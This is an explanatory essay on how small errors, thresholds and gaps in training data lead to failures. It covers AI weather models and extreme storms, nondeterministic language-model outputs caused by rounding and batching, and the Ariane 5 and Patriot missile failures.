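Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 °C. A single forecast of 22 °C scores 2, where lower is better. In an ensemble of two runs, at 18 °C and 22 °C, each run is off by 2 degrees, and the average distance between two randomly chosen runs (which may be the same one) is also 2 degrees. The ensemble's score is the average error minus half that distance, which is 1. Forecasts score better when their spread matches the real uncertainty.

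Small ensembles often miss rare events. If a storm has a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 independent runs will contain it (0.99⁵⁰). With 1,000 runs, about ten should contain it, and the chance of missing it entirely is below one in 10,000. Running a conventional model that many times takes a great deal of computing power.

### Models that learn from past weather

Conventional weather models calculate how air moves from the laws of physics. Learned models instead estimate the next state of the atmosphere from the present one with a neural network f:

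state at time t + Δt = f(state at time t)

The step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours, and models make longer forecasts by feeding their output back in as input. Most models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were among the first to match the best conventional forecasts, and they take much less computation to run. In an experiment by Selz and Craig, 50 three-day forecasts took 16 hours of processor time with Pangu-Weather and 2,900 hours with ICON, a German physics-based model run at a similar resolution.

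Learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many standard measures. Zhang and colleagues compared several with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted near-ground temperature better than HRES at most forecast ranges. Pangu-Weather did not, but all three predicted wind better than HRES.

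Newer models such as GenCast and FGN produce ensembles. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two versions set up for operational use beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the CRPS, by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones' forecasts of storms from 2023 to 2025 had an average advantage of at least a day over leading operational models, so its four-day forecast would be about as good as another model's three-day forecast. The improvement is large, but the developers evaluated their own model. WeatherNext Cyclones can also produce ensembles of up to 1,000 runs.

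### The missing butterfly effect

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model responds to small differences as the atmosphere does. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather and ICON from the atmosphere's state on 26 June 2021. In one experiment, the starting states differed by as much as current measurements are uncertain. In another, the differences were a thousand times smaller. The researchers measured how far the runs separated by their difference kinetic energy:

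DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u and v are the eastward and northward wind, and each variance is taken across the runs.

When the initial differences were of realistic size, DKE grew at similar rates in both models, by a factor of about 1.7 per day in ICON and, after an initial dip, 2.2 in Pangu-Weather. With tiny differences, DKE rose sharply in ICON within hours, as theory predicts, but in Pangu-Weather it grew at almost the same slow rate as before. After three days it was only 3.1 times its starting value, five orders of magnitude too low compared with ICON.

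Cutting the initial differences by a factor of 1,000 reduces DKE by a factor of a million. If DKE grows by a factor of 2.2 per day, it takes about two and a half weeks to return to its original level. Pangu-Weather's simulations therefore imply that every thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by another two and a half weeks, without limit. Someone who used the model to decide whether better weather satellites were worth their cost would greatly overestimate the benefit.

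A model can therefore be too insensitive as well as too sensitive. If it damps differences that would grow in the real atmosphere, its ensemble runs stay too close together and the forecast looks more certain than it should. The effect is modest at today's level of measurement error. After three days, Pangu-Weather's DKE was about half of ICON's, and its wind forecasts were slightly more accurate.

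Selz and Craig (2026) tested six learned models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a physics-based core. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors didn't grow rapidly. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the researchers ran the model on a different type of processor. Since the models differed widely in size and design, the researchers suspected that the training data was the cause.

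In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simplified atmosphere that Lorenz designed later, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed rapid error growth much like the simplified atmosphere's, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

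This suggests that leaving out small, fast processes helps a model predict the large-scale weather. The network learns their average effect without simulating the details through which errors grow. It is still chaotic, because it amplifies small differences exponentially, but it lacks the even faster error growth at small scales.

The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but small differences grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, differences grew almost as fast as in ICON, but forecasts were useful for only 2 days. This comparison is less conclusive because the 1-hour version feeds its output back 24 times as often, so ordinary compounding error could explain some of the lost accuracy. The 1-hour version also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and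 colleagues don't claim that it shows the real butterfly effect.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

The atmosphere would still be chaotic with better measurements or a better model, but a model's failure on an unfamiliar storm may depend entirely on which storms it was trained on. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers created artificial ones by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model from 2022.

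They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). In the ERA5 data, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a Category 3 cyclone, and 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest class. They made five training sets from 1979 to 2015 weather data and trained five copies of the model on each set, starting each copy from different random numbers.

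| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Without a random quarter of the data, but with every strong cyclone | About the same |
| Without any moment when a tropical cyclone was below 988 hPa, also a quarter of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Without strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Many western Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
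| Without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Many North Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, each with 51 slightly different starting states. When the models trained without strong cyclones started from a storm that was still weak, they predicted that it would strengthen for about a day, then almost stop strengthening as the real storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa. When they started from a storm that was already strong, they predicted that it would weaken.

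Removing a random quarter of the data to make the second training set did no harm, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause. The models trained without strong cyclones were also as good as the others at forecasting weaker cyclones, the paths of strong ones and the weather in general. A developer who checked only average accuracy would not have found the problem.

An ensemble would not have given a warning either. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 forecasts from these models (five copies, 51 starting states each) kept the storm's central pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Close agreement between runs normally means that the weather is predictable, but these runs agreed because they had the same gap in their training data, which changing the starting state doesn't fill.

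The laws that turn one day's weather into the next were the same in training and testing, so this is a covariate shift. The training data contained no examples of the strongest tropical cyclones, so reweighting it could not have corrected the shift.

Models trained on strong cyclones in one ocean did much better on those in another. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the models trained on everything. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location. All the training sets included strong storms from outside the tropics, but these didn't help, although their central pressure can be just as low. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. The model could apparently apply what it had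 learned in one place to storms in another, but only if the same physical mechanism drove them.

One might suspect that the models failed because nobody had built physics into them. Sun and colleagues checked a balance of forces that real cyclones approximately obey:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and r is the distance from the centre. The right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis effects of a wind of speed V, where f depends on latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, the models' forecasts violated this balance. But the models trained on all the data violated it about as badly and still predicted strong cyclones, so the missing training examples are the more likely cause.

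The experiment covered one model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in real record-breaking weather, which they defined as temperature or wind beyond a place's 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. HRES predicted these events better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at almost all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, and they mostly underestimated how hot or cold it would get. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

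Testing models only on events that turned out to be extreme can favour a model that constantly predicts extremes. The researchers therefore repeated the test on events where the forecast itself exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a preprint from October, reaches a different conclusion for record heat. It compares learned ensembles, rather than single forecasts, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On heat records, the average of the learned ensembles was typically off by 1.4 to 2.9 °C, depending on the forecast range, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the average of the physics-based ensemble. The learned ensembles also missed fewer records entirely. HRES was much more accurate on records than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, so a learned model can be less accurate than HRES and still more accurate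 than the ensemble average.

Both results can be right, but the preprint weakens the claim that physics-based forecasts are generally better at extremes. A conventional ensemble with a statistical correction based on past errors did about as well as the learned models, though, so some of their lead over the uncorrected physics-based forecasts may come from removing systematic errors.

Local records are also an easier test than the withheld cyclones. A temperature that breaks the record in Siberia may be common elsewhere, and the cyclone experiment showed that a model can learn from other regions. This may explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls this kind of learning "translocation".

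Results for individual events vary too. In a 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues note that learned models predicted the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but not the rare paths that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. A good average score for cyclones is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict an unusual one well.

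### Artificial storms as training data

To fill such gaps in the training data, developers may have to simulate storms that have never occurred. The atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes could help. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to a simulation's starting state that would turn an ordinary storm into an extreme one. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With the changes, the simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the American East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure also fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The method worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes as well.

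Artificial storms are only as realistic as the model that produces them, so a learned model with an implicit ceiling on storm intensity would be a poor source. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulations more promising, but caution that researchers still need to learn how to insert artificial cyclones into a realistic global atmosphere without causing unphysical forecasts.

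## Language models: rounding errors, server load and prompt wording

Like a learned weather model, a language model takes its own output as input, so a small difference at one step can affect every later one. Some differences come from users, who may phrase the same question in two ways. Others arise inside the computer and can make a model answer an identical question differently even when its operators have switched off all deliberate randomness.

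### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score z, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j

The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The temperature T controls how random the pick is. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

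Even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different texts. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit of one score can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the two outputs may never match again.

Longer texts contain more of these close decisions. If a tiny error changed one token choice in 1,000 (an invented figure), a 200-token answer would change about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18), and a 10,000-token answer would almost certainly change somewhere.

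### Addition that depends on order

The tiny errors come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. In the second, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the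 result rounds back to 1, and it does so again after adding 0.0027.

### How other users' requests change an answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows how much rounding errors can change a model's output. The company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

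Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), and every result was the same to the last bit. A language model's ordinary calculations don't depend on which of the GPU's many cores finishes first, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce exactly the same outputs. The lab therefore found it incomplete to explain varying outputs, as is popular, by saying that the order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

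However, the set of requests keeps changing. Servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch is larger when the server is busy. When a batch is too small to give every core a whole sum to work on, the software may split a long sum among several cores and add their partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks. One user's answer therefore depends on how many others are using the server, even though no information passes between them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also identifies batch size as the factor that makes outputs vary on a single GPU.

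The remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size. For example, it can always split a long sum into pieces of 256 numbers, however many cores are free. With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower. In figures from September 2025, generating 1,000 short texts on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The engineers had put little effort into making the new software fast. The method also guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software.

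### Reasoning models on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations for two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH500.

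| Model | Accuracy on AIME | Answer length on AIME | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 9,349 tokens | 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 211 tokens | 0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 119 tokens | 0.9 points |

The 9.2 points are less alarming than they look because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a model answered every problem by tossing a coin, its score would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. An estimate from 12 runs is also imprecise, so the true figure may well be lower. On the larger MATH500, newly right and newly wrong answers mostly cancelled out.

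The researchers also looked at the point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair implies a gap of 0.125 between the two logits, which is the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. A single rounding step could therefore account for the whole difference between the runs.

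Using more precise numbers nearly solves the problem. In bfloat16, over 90% of the MATH500 problems produced texts that were not identical across configurations, compared with only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. But 32-bit calculation takes twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged. Unlike batch-invariant software, it also reduces differences between types of GPU, though it doesn't remove them.

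Researchers who only want a reliable score can average many randomly sampled runs instead. For the first model in the table, the standard deviation of the AIME score across configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem to 0.4 with 64.

Batch-invariant software lets users choose when a model's answers vary, whereas rounding errors add randomness whether users want it or not. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and treats a model's variability as valuable, but users of batch-invariant software can still get varied answers by setting the temperature above zero.

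### Is this chaos?

Three papers from 2026 describe language models as chaotic, but they tested different perturbations and measured different effects. Not all of them found the exponential growth of small differences that defines chaos in the strict sense.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied the calculation of a single token in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers moved the input x by a small distance ε in a direction v and compared the model's final internal state f before and after:

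D = |f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε

They found three regimes, depending on the size of ε. When ε is very small, rounding removes the change and the output stays the same to the last bit. When ε is somewhat larger, the change is not rounded away, but rounding errors dominate the result, so D can be enormous and depends little on the direction. When ε is larger still, the model responds to the change itself, more strongly in some directions than in others. On Llama, the first regime ended at an ε of around 10⁻¹⁰ in each of the 4,096 directions they tested.

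The enormous values of D come partly from dividing a small jump by an even smaller ε. To see whether such jumps could change a token, the researchers constructed an input at which two tokens were almost tied and moved it in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The leading token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring positions. Because one pass through the model has a fixed number of steps, this is extreme sensitivity near a threshold rather than chaos. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that such instability explains why teams of AI agents failed on 23% to 31% of tasks in earlier studies.

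In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tracked complete answers from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They added slight noise to the prompt's embeddings and used greedy decoding. In about 90% of the pairs of answers they compared, the two texts were identical at first. The difference was visible only in the model's internal state, where it sometimes shrank. Once the two runs produced different tokens, the texts diverged rapidly.

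The researchers also limited how many recent tokens the model could use. With very short limits, the texts diverged almost immediately. With medium limits they never did, because the altered prompt dropped out of range before it had changed a token. With long limits the texts diverged again, but later. When a model can use the whole conversation, a tiny difference at the beginning can therefore still change a token much later.

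Jaca and colleagues call this a hallmark of chaos, but they concede that they could not reliably estimate a Lyapunov exponent because the differences grew in jumps instead of smoothly. This is a serious gap in the evidence. The jumps occur because text consists of separate tokens, so two texts can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount. A more accurate description of ordinary generation is that a threshold turns a tiny numerical difference into a different token, and feedback carries the change into later tokens.

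### A loop that can be chaotic

A model can be chaotic in the strict sense if it feeds back something that varies continuously. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop based on Soft Thinking, an experimental method that doesn't choose a token at each step. It feeds back the average of all the tokens' embeddings e_t, weighted by their probabilities:

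next x = Σ p_t(x) × e_t, summed over all tokens t

Jones kept the prompt fixed and gave the model only the latest x, so the same rule applied at every step. An average of embeddings always lies within their range, so the system is bounded. These two properties let him calculate Lyapunov exponents for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

The loop either settled into repeating a phrase or became chaotic, depending on the temperature T and on a fixed vector added to the model's internal state. The effect of a small change over one step is the product of 1/T, the spread of the embeddings among the likely next tokens, and the network's response. A very high temperature makes 1/T small, so differences die out. At a very low temperature, a single token usually gets almost all the probability, so the spread is close to zero. Chaos occurs at temperatures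 in between, where several different tokens are likely.

Jones then ran loops of the smallest model twice with 64-bit numbers, changing only how the software grouped the loops into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 loops that repeated a phrase. In one part of the study, the chaotic loops had a median exponent of 0.30 per step. At that rate, a rounding difference of one part in 10¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to grow to 1%. In repeating loops, such a difference usually shrinks.

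In bfloat16, almost all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the repeating ones. Rounding errors in that format are already so large that they barely have to grow, so it hardly matters whether the loop is chaotic.

### When a different text means a different answer

When the text changes, the answer often stays the same. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct birthplaces for Feynman. Islam and colleagues measured internal states and near-ties, and Jaca and colleagues measured how texts diverged, but neither study measured how many answers became wrong. Jones compared final answers after changing only the batch. The table gives some of the results for two-digit addition and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

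| Method and model | Task | Answered correctly | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Thinking, Qwen2.5-0.5B, temperature 1 | Additions | 23 of 96 | 56% |
| Soft Thinking, Qwen2.5-0.5B, temperature 2.5 | Additions | 90 of 96 | None |
| Soft Thinking, Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 2.5 | Additions | 96 of 96 | None |
| Soft Thinking, Qwen2.5-7B, published settings | GSM8K | 22–30% | 21% |
| Greedy decoding with written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 89% | 2.3% |

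Answers changed mostly where the model was doing badly. A model that can solve a problem may reach the same answer by many routes, but a guess can easily change. Many changes replaced one wrong answer with another. In the fourth row, 21% of answers changed, but only 6.2% went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

In three reasoning models, the new batch changed between 10% and 29% of the answers, nearly all on problems where the model had reached its length limit in at least one run. Where the model had finished both times, the batch changed 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary random sampling. Length limits may also explain part of the swings that Yuan and colleagues found on AIME, since they cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. But one of Jones's models still changed 9% to 17% of its answers when he raised its length limit, so the question isn't settled.

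Jones found no sign that chaos itself makes ordinary answers worse. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on multiplications whose prompts produced a chaotic loop, but this gap disappeared once he accounted for the problems' difficulty.

### Formatting and wording

Users also make small changes, such as typing in capitals or labelling options with numbers instead of letters. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting alone produced large differences in accuracy, and they urged researchers to report results for a range of plausible formats.

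Part of the effect of prompt wording came from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 wordings of each task. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, the measured accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% on one set of science questions depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers freely and a second language model judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

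The ranking of models also became more stable. Among four open models, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge, so the added stability probably didn't come just from the judge overlooking mistakes. Results were also stable without a judge on mathematics problems, where the scoring software recognised different ways of writing the same answer.

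Individual answers were less stable than these averages. The annotators checked 50 questions from each of six test sets. For 27% of the questions, the verdict of right or wrong changed at least once across the 12 wordings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48%. The average hardly moved because some answers became right while others became wrong, but this doesn't help a user who asks a question once. Rounding errors may have caused some of these changes, since a model can change its answer even when the wording stays the same.

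The newest models in that study date from early 2025, and later work still finds problems. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested a prompt that told models to put their result in a box and showed the format as a box containing the word "ANSWER". Some models printed that box unchanged, so their answers contained no result for any scoring method to find. A prompt with a worked example gave the highest accuracy on four of the six models tested.

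Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open models on prompts that differed only in details such as letter case and separators, and concluded that several factors determine how sensitive a model is. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even strong models did much worse with their least favourable wording, which was often hard to predict. Questions about values and politics are a particular concern. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* points to studies in which reordering the options or paraphrasing strongly affected the answers, so one questionnaire is weak evidence that a model has a stable political view.

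### Telling unfamiliar wording from noise

Phrasing that was rare in the training data is a covariate shift if the right answer stays the same. Rounding noise is not a distribution shift, because the prompt does not change. An intermediate case is a rewording that was common in the training data but reverses a close choice between two tokens.

Developers can separate these effects by running their prompts on batch-invariant software and identical hardware. This removes the rounding noise, so any remaining differences at temperature zero come from the wording. If one style of wording lowers accuracy across many questions, it is probably unfamiliar to the model, and more varied training data may help. If the style gains about as many right answers as it loses, it is more likely to be reversing close choices, and more training examples in that style may do little good.

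Rounding errors can cause distribution shift during training. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to generate a model's answers and another to adjust the model based on them. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the model learns from answers that follow a different distribution from its own. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, prevented the collapse. Making the two programs' calculations identical to the last bit also prevented it, by removing the shift.

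## Three failures without machine learning: Ariane 5, the Patriot missile and the Millennium Bridge

Rounding errors, thresholds and feedback also cause failures in systems that contain no learned model. The Ariane 5 rocket and the Patriot air-defence system failed because of short, hand-coded calculations, and London's Millennium Bridge swayed because of the way people walk. Each design was sound in the conditions its engineers expected, and investigators later explained in detail why it failed in others.

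### Ariane 5 and a leftover calculation

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the accident to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

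The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measured how the rocket turned and accelerated. The main computer used these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two such units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running on standby.

Before launch, each unit has to determine which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. One result, the horizontal bias, depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program calculated the bias as a 64-bit number and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can only range from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the horizontal bias became too large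 to convert.

The standby unit registered an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent out a diagnostic message, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore it apart.

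In the Ariane 5 failure, a threshold amplified the effect of a small change. A horizontal bias of 32,767 would have done no harm, because nothing used the value in flight, but a slightly higher value destroyed the rocket.

### Why the check was missing and the function was still running

Engineers had already identified seven variables that might become too large to convert. They protected only four of them, because every check takes processing time and they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that these were either physically limited or far from the conversion limit.

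That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, because the rocket's path over the first 40 seconds kept the value well within range. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

The alignment function was still running because of a requirement more than ten years old. If controllers halted a countdown in its last few seconds, a normal realignment would take at least 45 minutes, which could make them miss a short launch window. Designers of the earlier Ariane rockets therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

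Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they were reluctant to change a program that worked. The alignment function was set to run for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so it failed about ten seconds before it would have stopped by itself.

### Why the backup did not help

A second unit protects against random faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit breaks down by chance on one flight in 1,000. If the two units break down independently, both will fail on one flight in a million. Now suppose that on another flight in 1,000, conditions trigger an error in the software that both units share. A rocket with one unit then fails on about 2 flights in 1,000, and a rocket with two fails on about 1. The second unit halves the risk instead of almost eliminating it,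 and a third identical unit would barely reduce it further.

Ariane 5 was a worse case because its normal trajectory triggered the error. A backup with different software might have kept working, unless its programmers had made the same assumption about velocity. Waymo's cars have a similar weakness, because if one car mishandles a road layout, the others probably will too.

The rule that shut the units down also came from a concern with random faults, where it makes sense to switch off a broken part and rely on its twin. But both units were healthy. The board thought they could have kept sending their best estimates, and recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop doing so.

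### What the tests left out

Engineers had tested the reference unit under harsher physical conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. They could have simulated the trajectory on the ground by feeding the unit artificial acceleration signals while rotating it on a turntable. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the fault, but they used a software model instead of the real units. The project team had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, because the test signals could not match the units' precision and engineers considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on separate tests and on earlier use in Ariane 4.

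The unit's specification did not mention the operating limits that resulted from how engineers had programmed it, and they had not explained in the source code why they left three variables unprotected. The board wanted to require a statement of operating limits for every mission-critical device, because comparing the unit's limits with Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the conflict.

A person who compared the code with the trajectory could have found the fault. The unprotected conversion was visible in the code, and simulations with the real flight path later reproduced the whole failure. But as the board acknowledged, finding the fault was harder in practice, because reviewers in a programme of this size deal with thousands of potential problems.

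The board's 14 recommendations included switching off alignment at lift-off and running no function in flight unless the rocket needed it. The board also called for complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, outside experts in reviews, and a list of every assumption the code made about the values it received.

### The Patriot's clock

The Patriot failure also began with a number that did not fit in the space available, but its error built up over four days. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, another 97 were wounded, and the Patriot battery fired no missiles. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the software.

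When the Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and then looks only in that area, called the range gate. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software had to convert the count into seconds.

One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal:

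0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary

The computer worked with 24 bits and cut off the rest. GAO's published errors match a value with 23 binary places, which is 838,860 / 8,388,608. This is too small by

0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds per tick

The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. At ten ticks per second, 100 hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was

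3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), so it covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives a larger shift because it implies a speed nearer 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m |
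| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m |

If the Patriot's computer had converted two clock readings in the same way and subtracted one from the other, their errors would have almost cancelled. For readings one second apart, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels around two millimetres. The software must therefore have compared times that were inconsistent in some way that GAO's report does not describe.

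### A steady error and a threshold

The clock error grew in proportion to the running time, rather than exponentially as in a chaotic system. This steady growth led to a sudden failure because the system could track a Scud only inside the range gate. Officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% after eight hours, which implies 50% after 20 hours and 250% after 100.

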